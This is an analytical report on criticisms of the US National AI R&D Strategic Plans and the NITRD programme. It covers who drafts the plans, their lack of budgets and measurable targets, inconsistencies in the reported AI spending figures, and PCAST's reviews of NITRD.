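# Criticisms of the US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plans and of NITRD Coordination

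## How the plans are written and what NITRD can do

The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plans set the US government's priorities for the AI research it funds. The White House published them in 2016, 2019 and 2023, and in 2025 it asked the public for comments on a successor. The plans cover research, datasets, test facilities and training, and they do not regulate companies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, leads the planning. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), a much older programme that coordinates federal computing research, helps agencies write the plans and reports what the agencies spend.

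Critics complain that the plans include no funding or measurable targets, that the spending reports show little about whether coordination works, and that the dangers of the most capable AI systems get too little attention. They direct some of these complaints at the wrong office. To tell which ones, readers need to know who writes the plans, who controls the money and what Congress asked for.

### Who does what

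Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. OSTP also helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's annual budget request, review agencies' proposed research spending. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body, coordinates work that crosses departments. Its Select Committee on AI issued the latest plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). OSTP's director chaired both the Council and the committee.

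NITRD sits lower in the same structure. Congress started it with the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, when the concern was supercomputers and fast networks. It had 18 member agencies when the Congressional Research Service described it in *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2016). By December 2024 it had 24, and more than 80 agencies took part in some of its activities, according to the *Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024) by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which conducts the legally required reviews of NITRD. The NITRD subcommittee, made up of senior officials from the member agencies and representatives of OSTP and OMB, runs the programme.

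The National Coordination Office does NITRD's daily work. Its 17 people in fiscal 2025 included program managers, technical coordinators and financial analysts. They support the meetings, publish requests for public comment and oversee the budget supplement, an annual report that totals computing research spending by agency and by program component area (a budget category such as AI or cybersecurity). The office is tied to the White House through OSTP, whose director appoints the office's director. The appointee counts as OSTP staff and co-chairs the NITRD subcommittee.

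Interagency working groups, which generally meet once a month, draft the plans. The AI working group has 32 participating agencies, according to NITRD, and its co-chairs come from the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Council published the names of the 27 people on the 2023 plan's writing team. All were from federal bodies, including ten from NIST. The National Science Foundation, a primary funder of basic computer science, had one person on the team, as did the National Coordination Office. OSTP and OMB had none, though OSTP's director chaired the committee that issued the plan. Such a team was unlikely to rank one agency's programmes above another's or tell any agency to stop doing something. This is a guess about incentives, but the breadth of the plan's nine strategies is consistent with it.

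### Why NITRD holds no purse

NITRD has no research appropriation of its own. Congress appropriates money to each agency, which spends it through its own grant competitions and laboratories. Each agency decides which part of that spending counts as NITRD spending, sorts it into program component areas and reports the figures. The National Coordination Office compiles them.

The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) lists a request of $7.8 billion for NITRD, including $2.8 billion for AI. The request covers money for the participating agencies' own budgets, so NITRD cannot hand it out. If Congress closed NITRD, the research money would stay with those agencies.

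Agencies pay even the coordination office's running costs, under a formula based on each agency's past NITRD spending. In principle, an agency could reduce its share by labelling less of its research as NITRD's. That incentive must be tiny, since the agencies share the cost of 17 salaries and report billions in spending, and agencies told PCAST that they found their contributions worthwhile. But the arrangement leaves the office dependent on the goodwill of the agencies it coordinates.

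NITRD can bring officials together, compare their programmes, and draft documents. If someone at the Department of Energy learns at a monthly meeting that NIST is already building a dataset Energy was about to commission, Energy can drop its project. NITRD cannot force it to do so or move the savings to a topic that the strategic plan ranks higher. NITRD says it wants "the most effective coordination of agency budget requests, investments, and programs", and OMB's seat on the subcommittee makes that aim somewhat more realistic. But NITRD still has to rely on persuasion, and PCAST thought the office had little contact with OMB's budget examiners.

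The agencies, OMB and Congress decide which research to fund, so NITRD is not responsible when a line of research goes unfunded. It is responsible for the quality of the drafting, and partly responsible for the figures, since agencies choose what to count.

### Three plans in seven years

The first plan came out under President Obama in October 2016 and had seven strategies. The 2019 update, under President Trump, added an eighth, on public-private partnerships. The 2023 update, under President Biden, reaffirmed all eight and added a ninth, on international collaboration. In the 2023 version they run, in shortened form:

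1. Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research.
2. Find good ways for people and AI to work together.
3. Study AI's ethical, legal and social effects and respond to them.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Build public datasets and test environments that researchers can share.
6. Use standards and benchmarks to evaluate AI systems.
7. Better understand the needs of the AI research workforce.
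8. Expand public-private partnerships.
9. Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration.

Officials requested public comments before each update, in September 2018 and February 2022. For the 2023 version, they judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid and carried over text from both earlier plans. The process is slow for this field. The 2022 comment period ended in March, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the plan appeared in May 2023. The plan still addressed measuring and managing the risks of generative AI under its first strategy.

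### What Congress asked for

The White House produced the 2016 and 2019 plans on its own initiative. Congress made the plan a legal requirement with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a volume of the US Code, calls for a strategic plan that "establishes goals, priorities, and metrics for guiding and evaluating" the agencies' work. Congress allowed two years for the first plan and required it to be "updated not less than every 3 years".

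The goals and metrics have to cover how agencies will:

- pick the research areas that need federal leadership and investment;
- support long-term funding for interdisciplinary AI research and education;
- support work on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues";
- make curated, secure and privacy-protected datasets available;
- provide computing, networking and data facilities;
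- coordinate education and workforce training;
- coordinate a national network of AI research institutes.

Safety is one word in the middle of the Act's list of societal issues. The list does not name frontier AI risk, meaning serious harm from the most capable systems through misuse or loss of human control, although Congress asked elsewhere in the Act for advice on "progress toward artificial general intelligence".

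Congress paired the plan with requirements for budgeting, reporting and review. Each year the same officials must propose a coordinated interagency budget to OMB, which is meant to balance funding so that it is sufficient for the goals. They must also report to Congress on spending within 90 days of the president's budget request. A National AI Advisory Committee, whose members the Secretary of Commerce appoints from companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories, advises on how far the government has met its goals by the plan's own metrics. The design is sensible in principle, but the committee needs those metrics to judge progress, and critics say the plans have not supplied them.

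These duties fall on an interagency committee, not on NITRD. OSTP's director co-chairs the committee with an official from the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy, in yearly rotation. Complaints about missing metrics or a missing budget therefore belong with OSTP and the Select Committee, even if the AI working group drafted the text.

The government has been late with both the strategic plan and the annual report. The first plan under the Act was due by 1 January 2023 and came out that May. Counting three years from then, the next is due in May 2026. The fiscal 2026 budget supplement, which also serves as the Act's annual report, is dated May 2026, a year after the 2 May 2025 budget request it supplements.

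### The plan that has not arrived

On 29 April 2025 the National Coordination Office, acting for OSTP, published a NITRD notice asking for comments on how "the previous administration's" plan could be "rewritten" to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The new plan would cover three to five years. The notice's wording marks a change from 2023, when officials mostly kept what they had inherited. Comments closed on 29 May. OSTP could also draw on 10,068 responses to an earlier request about a broader AI Action Plan.

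The White House published the Action Plan, a long list of recommended policy actions for the whole government, on 23 July 2025. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), one of these actions is to publish a new research and development strategic plan "led by OSTP, to guide Federal AI research investments". The Action Plan later calls this strategic plan "forthcoming" twice and assigns it topics, including the interpretability and control of AI systems.

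More than sixteen months later, the new AI plan is still forthcoming. In August 2026 OSTP produced a different strategy, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which the CHIPS and Science Act requires after each National Security Strategy. OSTP still had to produce an AI plan at that point, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. In late October the working group's page still had the April 2025 request at the top of its list of activities and no new plan, and there was still no sign of one as of early December.

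A press report and a web page are not enough to rule out a finished draft inside OSTP, but researchers and Congress cannot use an unpublished plan. On a three-year schedule, the update is about seven months overdue. The 2023 plan is still the most recent one published, and the administration has said it wants to rewrite it.

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents, without changing existing laws. The working group is therefore now called the Super Intelligence R&D working group.

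### Who the critics are

PCAST is closest to the process. The law requires an "independent assessment" of NITRD every three years, and since 2005 presidents have given that job to PCAST. Most of its members in 2024 worked outside government, and three of the six people who prepared that year's review were university researchers with no seat on the council. But Arati Prabhakar, one of PCAST's three co-chairs, was also OSTP's director. In that role she chaired the committee that issued the 2023 plan and had the power to appoint the head of the National Coordination Office. President Trump set up the present council by executive order and appointed its first members, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), so it is no further from the White House. These ties are a reason to give PCAST's criticism more weight than its praise, though they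 don't show that the 2024 review was soft, and PCAST did find faults.

The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service work for Congress, so they are independent of the White House. The Congressional Research Service explains programmes to legislators but does not recommend changes.

Legislators influence the process from outside the executive branch. They wrote the planning requirement and vote on the funding that NITRD lacks, and they can call officials in for questioning. Before a January 2026 hearing on the AI Action Plan, the House Science Committee (2026), which the president's party controlled, set out questions that included how OSTP was coordinating with agencies to carry out the plan.

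Think tanks have no formal role or special access. The Wilson Center, in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), audited the Action Plan's 103 recommendations and judged seven complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public records, which does not mean they were not done. Any outside audit of federal research planning is likely to have the same problem.

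Advocacy groups are the furthest removed from the writing of the plans, and they usually want something specific, such as more money for a field or more attention to a risk. They ordinarily take part by responding to requests for comments, as many others do. Their complaints about a strategic plan can still be valid, but they are often about which research the government should fund, and better drafting would not settle that.

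## Plans without budgets, targets or measures

A strategic plan changes research only if an agency asks for money to carry it out or moves money it already has. Several offices have to agree first, and none of them has to follow the plan.

### From strategy to appropriation

The 2023 plan came out in May 2023, two months after President Biden sent Congress his budget request for fiscal 2024, so the first request it could influence was the one for fiscal 2025. Agencies draft their requests over the summer, and OMB reviews them in the autumn. Biden sent the fiscal 2025 request to Congress in March 2024. A year later, Congress funded that fiscal year with a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly carries forward the previous year's funding. President Trump was in office by then, and about six weeks later the National Coordination Office asked the public how to rewrite the plan.

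The plan had one budget cycle under the president who issued it, and Congress kept funding nearly flat at the end of that cycle. Agencies could still direct existing money to the plan's topics, and some probably did, but outsiders cannot tell which grants would have gone elsewhere without the plan.

OSTP and OMB can tie priorities to money through the White House memorandum on research priorities, which guides agencies' budget requests. The current one, National Science and Technology Memorandum 5, covers fiscal 2028. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) distinguishes the memorandum, which sets budget priorities, from the strategy itself, which guides how agencies organise research for national security. An AI plan could bind agencies in practice if the memorandum repeated its priorities and OMB rejected budget requests that ignored them. Congressional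 appropriators could do the same by assigning sums to the plan's topics. However, other people make these decisions after OSTP has published the plan.

The 2016 plan set objectives for the executive branch as a whole and left each agency to pursue them as its own mission, legal authority and budget allowed. In the 2023 plan, the National Science and Technology Council said the federal role includes research on challenges "that other sectors will not address on their own". This is a reasonable rule for choosing topics, but it doesn't help an agency decide how to divide a limited budget among them.

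### Four questions for one strategy

Strategy 5 of the 2023 plan, on shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI, should be one of the easiest to make specific, because anyone can count datasets and note when an agency released them. So it is fair to ask which agency should do the work, how much it will cost, when it is due, and how anyone will measure the result.

The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), written by officials from the AI working group, is the official account of what agencies did. The table below compares it with one line of the fiscal 2027 budget request, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests advanced AI models. The budget line is as summarised in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

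| Question | Strategy 5: datasets and test environments | CAISI in the fiscal 2027 request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which agency? | 13 of 21 agencies report "some level of effort" | NIST |
| How much money? | No figure | $27 million, including an increase of about $16 million |
| By when? | No date | Fiscal 2027 |
| Measured how? | An X beside each agency involved | 34 new posts for AI work, but no measure of results |

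A budget request is supposed to contain a number, so it was bound to do better on the second question. Even the request does badly on the fourth, since hiring 34 people is not a result. But OSTP could have filled two of the gaps in Strategy 5 without committing any money, by naming a lead agency and setting a date for a first batch of datasets.

### More money or a better plan

Critics often ask for a bigger research budget and a better plan in the same document. These requests should be treated separately because OSTP can rewrite its plan but cannot appropriate money.

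In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, proposed raising federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026, the largest figure in the debate. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), a think tank that the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, later founded, put actual spending at roughly $3 billion. The target mirrors what the government spends on biomedical research, and SCSP itself describes it as a spending goal and not an end. The comparison can show that the government spends less on AI than on medicine, but not which AI research is missing.

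SCSP's smaller comparisons are more useful. The National Science Foundation (NSF) requested $62 million for its AI research institutes, although 30 institutes at $4 million each would cost $120 million. Congress authorised up to $100 million a year for microelectronics research centres, enough for four at $25 million each, but the Department of Energy planned to spend $160 million over four years, or $40 million a year. NIST's laboratory programmes were more than $400 million below their authorised level.

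SCSP could calculate a shortfall in each of these cases because there was a written figure to compare against. The strategies in the AI plan have no such figures, so nobody can do the same for them. The cases also show that a written figure guarantees little. An authorisation sets out in law what a programme may receive, but Congress often appropriates less. A target in an OSTP document would have even less force.

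Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI also wanted a larger budget for AI research outside defence, particularly for infrastructure. This is the first of eight proposals in its *Recommendations on Updating the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2022). Universities like Stanford would receive some of the money, which is a reason to look for independent support for the request but not to dismiss it.

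The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, made 15 recommendations in its *RFI Response* (2022), ranging from privacy-preserving computer vision to immigration rules for AI experts. CSET acknowledged that most of them would need additional resources. It advised agencies to reallocate funds or request more, and said OSTP must work with OMB to get them the appropriations. This advice addresses the central budget problem, but CSET gave no total cost for its recommendations and set no deadlines, so they would also do poorly on the same four questions.

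CSET's best idea for the plan itself was a new strategy on transparency. It wanted a public dashboard of federally funded AI grants, showing each grant's title, abstract, recipient, duration and value, so that researchers could track where the money went over time. More sensitive spending records would be kept in a secure system, where independent evaluators could use them to study the economic and social effects. CSET also asked the government to define the AI research workforce and publish data on it, partly to give policymakers measurable objectives. OSTP added a ninth strategy in 2023, but it was on international collaboration. NITRD's online repository of AI programmes and dashboard of AI spending provide some of what CSET wanted, but the repository lists programmes, each of which can contain hundreds of grants.

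The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) makes a similar request in *Strategies to Improve the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, but its aim is to get taxpayers value for money. It called for a framework to track whether spending on, say, computer vision had produced better research than spending on language processing, and whether some agencies and universities used grants better than others. CEI accepted that long-term projects may take years to show results, but it did not say what should count as a better result, which is hard to define. A count of papers would favour fields that publish quickly, and a count of commercial products would penalise basic research. Still, CEI was asking for a better plan, not a bigger budget, and OSTP could have acted on that request alone.

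Some commenters seemed unconcerned about the missing targets. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, answered the 2025 request for comments with advice on industry partnerships, shared computing for researchers and voluntary standards. It proposed no spending target and no way of measuring the plan's success. This is one submission among many, but companies that expect to benefit from shared computing have an obvious reason to care more about access to it than about whether OSTP sets targets and measures results.

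### How another OSTP plan fared

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has a general checklist for national strategies. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter to OSTP's director, gives six desirable characteristics:

- purpose, scope and methodology;
- problem definition and risk assessment;
- goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures;
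- resources, investments and risk management;
- organisational roles, responsibilities and coordination;
- integration and implementation.

GAO had applied the list to OSTP's 2020 strategic plan for advanced computing. In 2021 it recommended that OSTP address each item as far as practicable. OSTP agreed, except for any characteristics it considered unreasonable to include in a federal strategy. The roadmap that followed in May 2022 had no performance measures and no process for monitoring progress. In June 2024 the National Science and Technology Council published a progress report that summarised agencies' efforts, again without metrics. GAO accepted that report as meeting a separate recommendation to keep Congress informed, but left the recommendation on measures open.

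The manufacturing plan has a similar history. GAO asked OSTP in 2017 to identify the information it would collect to judge whether agencies were meeting the plan's objectives. The October 2022 update linked its goals clearly to its recommendations but still had no specific metrics.

The letter does not assess the AI plans, which may do well on purpose and goals. But OSTP was responsible for all of these plans, and the AI progress report appeared only a month after the computing one. Given OSTP's reservation about what belongs in a federal strategy, officials are more likely to have left measures out deliberately than to have forgotten them.

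### What Congress heard in 2026

Legislators questioned OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, twice in 2026. The House Science Committee held the first hearing on 14 January to examine the AI Action Plan and prepare to reauthorise the National AI Initiative Act. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the committee's briefing for members, shows that many of the Action Plan's recommendations name agencies, which is an advantage over the strategic plans. For example, the Action Plan proposed that NSF, the Department of Energy and NIST invest in automated laboratories, and NSF then offered up to $100 million for a network of them. NSF might have done so anyway, but outsiders can at least match the recommendation to the funding.

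Kratsios told the subcommittee that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Democrats disagreed. Haley Stevens of Michigan criticized a fiscal 2026 budget that she said cut NIST by $325 million and eliminated 500 laboratory jobs. Zoe Lofgren of California said she supported the plan's goals but saw a disconnect between them and the administration's actions. Most of her examples concerned state AI laws and government stakes in companies, so Stevens's complaint is the one relevant to research funding.

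Money was the subject of the second hearing, on 22 July. The House Science Committee gave members these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | −54.7% |
| NIST | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | −53.8% |
| AI work in NIST's emerging-technology programme | 56.0 | 73.0 | +30.4% |
| OSTP | 8.0 | 8.0 | none |

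The NIST total overstates the cut. Congress had added about $663 million of one-time projects to the agency's 2026 budget, and without them the reduction is roughly 28%, much of it from closing a programme that helps small manufacturers. One-time projects do not explain the reductions at NSF, which expected to fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. Its requests for AI ($655.2 million) and for its share of NITRD ($821.3 million) were below their fiscal 2025 levels.

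The first strategy in all three AI plans is long-term investment in research. In this request, the White House proposed to cut AI funding at a main source of basic computer science grants and increase it at the unit that tests companies' models. That change may be justified, but the 2023 plan gives no basis for judging it, because it does not rank one kind of research above the other, and nobody in the budget process had to explain the request in the plan's terms.

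Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that at the hearing Kratsios announced $5 billion to promote AI in science and confirmed that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it seems to be more redirected than new. The administration could evidently decide on a large sum for AI without a current strategic plan.

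Members also asked about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. If the members' figure is right, funding can be delayed even after Congress appropriates it, and a target that tracked only appropriations would miss the delay.

Kovac describes another proposal, draft OMB rules under which political appointees would replace peer reviewers in choosing which research proposals receive money. This would tie individual grants much more closely to White House priorities and give a president's plan real force. Thousands of scientists objected that it would damage US science. Kratsios defended the change by saying that fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas, and said NSF awards would still be based on merit. Critics who want plans to bind agencies should probably say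 whether they want political appointees to choose grants.

Congress could strengthen the planning duty if it reauthorises the 2020 Act. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dated 2 June, would amend the Act to give CAISI a basis in law. Its research provisions cover testbeds and an accompanying progress report, public data, grand challenges and a national computing resource. None of its section headings mentions the strategic plan, so the draft appears to leave the planning duty unchanged. Repeating the requirement would achieve little, because Congress has already asked for metrics and an agency or OSTP loses nothing by leaving them out.

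### The case for leaving targets out

OSTP's defenders can point out that the Constitution lets only Congress appropriate money, and that Congress often ignores the president's figures. It gave NIST more for fiscal 2026 than for 2025, even excluding one-time projects, despite the proposed cuts Stevens had complained about. Congress doesn't keep to its own figures either. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, and the president requested $14.9 billion less. If a request can fall so far below a figure in a statute, a figure in a strategic plan would carry little weight.

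Congress also gives agencies their own missions. The National Institutes of Health needs AI that works on medical data, and NASA needs AI for science and spaceflight. If OSTP set each of them a quota for research on a topic such as human-AI collaboration, they might have to fund work of little use to them. A plan with broad goals lets each agency contribute where it can.

The speed of the field also makes fixed research targets risky. In March 2022, CSET agreed with the plan then in force that human-level AI was likely still decades away. That forecast has held up poorly. Research targets based on it would also have become outdated, and agencies might have spent years meeting them. CEI, which is outside government, similarly argued that a national strategy can do only so much because AI spreads across so many sectors and changes so fast.

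These are good arguments against five-year dollar targets, but much weaker ones against naming a lead agency or promising a list of datasets within a year. The law already requires an update every three years, so a bad target need not last long. Even an unmet target helps Congress see where the money or the work fell short. The CHIPS Act figures had little force, but without them SCSP could not have shown how far NIST's laboratories were from the level Congress had in mind.

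The remaining defence is that agencies did the work, and the National Science and Technology Council offers the 2024 progress report as proof. The report describes a "comprehensive response" to the 2023 plan. It lists activities by strategy and then alphabetically by agency, and marks between 11 and 18 of the 21 agencies as contributing to each strategy.

Some entries do contain results that a budget table would not show. In a Census Bureau pilot, staff automated the comparison of satellite images to find changes in housing, and early models took a fraction of the time that manual checking had taken. A Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme on air combat had moved its AI pilots beyond simulated aircraft. But these are achievements of particular programmes, and nothing connects the satellite project to a goal in the plan that the Census Bureau might otherwise have missed.

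The dates make it even harder to connect the reported work to the plan. The report covers four years, but the plan was only 14 months old when the report appeared. It emphasises work done after the plan's release but also includes earlier work, which cannot have been a response to the plan. Agencies that carried on as before would still have received many marks, because the strategies are broad enough to cover most of what an AI research agency does.

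The marks can also understate an agency's work. In 2022, CSET singled out the Census Bureau's data modernisation as an example for other agencies to follow, yet the bureau has no mark under Strategy 5, which covers shared datasets. Perhaps its work did not fit the working group's definition, or nobody reported it. An outside reviewer might have asked why the mark was missing, but twelve officials wrote the report, eleven of them from agencies whose work it describes.

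## What the spending figures show about coordination

The annual budget supplement gives a dollar figure for each agency, where the progress report has only an X. These figures are limited evidence of whether coordination has changed what agencies fund, because each agency decides for itself what counts as AI, and some appear to have changed their definitions from one edition to the next.

### From a grant to a line in a table

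When the National Coordination Office asks for the year's figures for the supplement, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses keywords and software, according to PCAST, to identify research, including university grants, that fits NITRD's 12 program component areas. NIH reports only a total for each area, so readers can see how much it reported under large-scale data management, for example, but not which grants it counted.

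Reporting of AI spending began with the fiscal 2020 budget request, after an executive order required a standard way of counting it. NITRD divides this spending into core AI and crosscut AI. Core AI is research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision, and has its own category. Crosscut AI is the part of spending in other categories that also supports AI. If an agency spends $10 million on a robot and judges 30% of the work to be AI, the full $10 million appears under robotics and $3 million of it also counts towards the AI total.

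An agency's reported AI spending can include projects that only use AI, and it can rise when the agency relabels existing work. For example, a hypothetical agency makes two $10 million grants. One pays computer scientists to design a new learning algorithm, and the other pays a hospital to look for tumours in scans with an existing AI model. Both can count as AI, so the agency reports $20 million, although only the first grant is meant to improve AI. A year later, someone notices that an old $10 million project on medical images now involves machine learning, and relabels it. The agency then reports $30 million, a rise of 50%, although its total spending has not changed.

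### The AI totals

The table gives the totals, in millions of dollars, from the two latest editions of the supplement. These are the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) and the council's fiscal 2026 edition, published in May 2026. Enacted and estimated figures reflect what Congress appropriated. "Actual" figures show final budget authority, the amount an agency could legally commit, which may differ from the amount it spent.

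| Fiscal year | Status | Defence | Non-defence | Total | Edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Actual | 650.9 | 2,471.0 | 3,121.9 | November 2024 |
| 2024 | Enacted | 714.5 | 2,263.0 | 2,977.5 | November 2024 |
| 2024 | Actual* | 805.6 | 3,105.7 | 3,911.3 | May 2026 |
| 2025 | Requested | 676.1 | 2,640.0 | 3,316.1 | November 2024 |
| 2025 | Estimated* | 854.5 | 3,336.8 | 4,191.3 | May 2026 |
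| 2026 | Requested | 636.1 | 2,186.7 | 2,822.8 | May 2026 |

*Includes supplemental funds, which Congress provides on top of regular appropriations.

Defence here means the Pentagon and its research agency, DARPA. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency is counted as non-defence. NITRD describes the AI series on its dashboard as "nondefense", but the total includes the Pentagon's offices, which account for about a fifth of the fiscal 2025 request. The dashboard has no figures after that request.

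The figures for earlier years are harder to reconcile. An older NITRD dashboard lists $2,949.2 million enacted for fiscal 2023 and $3,085.8 million requested for 2024. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) puts the 2023 request at $1.8 billion, but NITRD put the 2024 request 19.2% above the 2023 one, which implies about $2.6 billion. The Pentagon had only just begun reporting AI research in this form, so defence spending may explain the gap.

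Official sources can differ on the same budget request. For fiscal 2025, the White House's *President Biden's 2025 Budget Invests in Science and Technology* (2024) lists $1.6 billion for AI at NIH and $729 million at NSF, while the supplement lists $1.117 billion for NIH and $690.5 million for NSF.

Budget requests are also a poor guide to later spending estimates. The president asked for $84.8 million for core AI work at NIST in fiscal 2025, about twice the 2024 level, but the later estimate was $47.1 million.

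### One year, two totals

The table has two rows for fiscal 2024. The AI total is 31% higher in the later edition, while total NITRD spending is only 8% higher. Supplemental funds explain little of the AI increase, since they added only $78 million to core AI. Some of it may be a real increase in spending. The National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to exceed their requests in high-priority fields because they receive and fund more proposals.

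NIH's figures, though, suggest a change in how it counts AI spending. The November 2024 edition puts the AI share of NIH's data-management research at 30.5% in each fiscal year from 2023 to 2025, while the May 2026 edition puts it at 40.3% in each year from 2024 to 2026. A real research portfolio is unlikely to stay that steady. NIH seems to pick one percentage per edition and apply it to every year, and the switch to the higher percentage added about $130 million to its AI total for fiscal 2024. The new percentage may well be more accurate, but this is the same problem as with the relabelled medical project, on a larger scale. It also means that NIH's AI figure for 2026 cannot show whether the agency planned to favour AI within data-management research.

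The Department of Energy's figures for 2024 changed even more. Excluding the nuclear weapons agency, the department's AI total more than doubled, from about $183 million to $408 million, while its NITRD total rose by 11%. The figure for research on new supercomputing technology fell from $526 million to $167 million, and the figure for supercomputing infrastructure and applications rose from $418 million to $755 million. The combined total for these two categories hardly changed, so the department probably moved projects from one to the other.

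### The request for 2026

The request for fiscal 2026 mostly reflects a change of policy. It is a third below the 2025 estimate, both for AI and for NITRD as a whole. The National Science and Technology Council presents the request as giving priority to AI, but AI's share of the total stays at 36%. The request cuts core AI by 22%, which is less than average, and crosscut AI by 46%.

Comparing a request with an estimate exaggerates the cut, because agencies often receive more than the president requested. Requested AI funding fell by 15%, though the later edition's broader counting may understate the drop.

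The Congressional Research Service calculated that the president's request for all federal research was only 6% below the 2025 level. The proposed cut to computing research was much deeper, and reductions at NSF and NIH account for about 60% of the NITRD cut. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that the president proposed taking $4.9 billion from NSF while keeping its AI and quantum research at current levels. In the supplement, however, NSF's AI spending falls by 42%, from $890 million to $517 million. Either the White House was using a narrower definition of AI, or it did not keep its promise in the detailed budget.

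By the time the Council published these figures, Congress had already given NSF more than twice what the president requested. The 2026 column is a very misleading guide to what agencies are spending, as the Council partly acknowledges in a footnote.

A president's priorities, a decision in Congress or a new keyword search would be enough to explain any of these swings, even if a working group had no influence.

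### What PCAST found

PCAST had already seen the main problem with the categories in December 2024. Its review group, which included Nvidia's chief scientist, consulted 13 people whom PCAST listed as "external experts", though all were federal officials. Five worked at OSTP, and three were current or former leaders of the National Coordination Office. None was a grant recipient or worked for Congress, the supplement's official audience.

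PCAST's review covers the $10.91 billion that the president requested for NITRD in fiscal 2024 and attributes almost 80% of it to five agencies: the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense, NIH, NSF and DARPA. In the enacted figures for the same year, their share is about 91%. PCAST often could not determine what the requested money was for.

PCAST could not separate research on a technology from research that uses it. NIH reports more NITRD spending than any other agency, partly because biomedical scientists use so much computing and partly because NIH is good at identifying those projects. PCAST thought many experts would name NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense as the leaders in developing new computing technology, but a legislator reading the table might conclude that NIH leads.

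It recommended that agencies split the figure for each program component area into four parts:

- research that advances the technology;
- research that uses the technology for the agency's mission;
- investment in infrastructure;
- the cost of running that infrastructure.

If this is too much work at first, agencies could report research on a technology separately from everything else. In the invented example, the algorithm grant would count toward the first total and the hospital grant toward the second. The relabelled project would probably raise only the second total, so readers would see that research on AI itself had not grown. Agencies could still relabel projects, but the relabelling would be easier to notice.

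PCAST also found that the categories resembled the computing field of a decade earlier more than the current one. It blamed the inertia of interagency work and the agencies' reluctance to change their record-keeping, and wanted the National Coordination Office to create new categories from scratch. PCAST accepted the best argument for keeping the old categories, that fixed categories let people track spending over time, but thought they had become too outdated to be worth preserving. The NIH figures weaken that argument further, because the share of NIH's work counted as AI jumped while the category kept the same name.

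PCAST had given much of this advice before. In 2010 it recommended separating the working groups from the budget categories, and in 2013, 2015 and 2021 it recommended changing the categories themselves. Officials made some changes each time. For instance, after the 2013 and 2015 reviews they retired or renamed several outdated categories on a list they had not changed since the 1990s. In 2024 PCAST judged that both problems needed a more thorough fix.

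Seventeen months later, the May 2026 supplement had the same 12 categories and none of the four subdivisions. A new administration was in office by then and may not have felt bound to follow its predecessor's advisers. PCAST had also welcomed plans for a shorter document with more about outcomes and coordination and with the details online. The National Science and Technology Council made the new edition much shorter, but it replaced the lists of joint activities and the agency-by-agency reasons for budget changes with one paragraph on why spending fell.

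PCAST was also unhappy that President Biden's 20,000-word executive order on AI, issued in 2023, did not mention NITRD. The order named OSTP 21 times, NSF 15 times and NIST 12 times. PCAST called the omission an oversight and urged NITRD to get involved with the many new federal AI bodies. The omission may instead mean that the White House wanted agencies with money and staff, and did not think NITRD could get things done.

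### Did coordination move any money?

Despite these faults, PCAST's first finding was that NITRD "continues to be useful and cost-effective". PCAST relied largely on agencies saying they were satisfied, though it was also impressed by the staff and the quality of their documents. It did not estimate any savings or compare them with the office's costs. PCAST was also not independent of the office, since OSTP's director co-chaired PCAST and appoints the head of the office.

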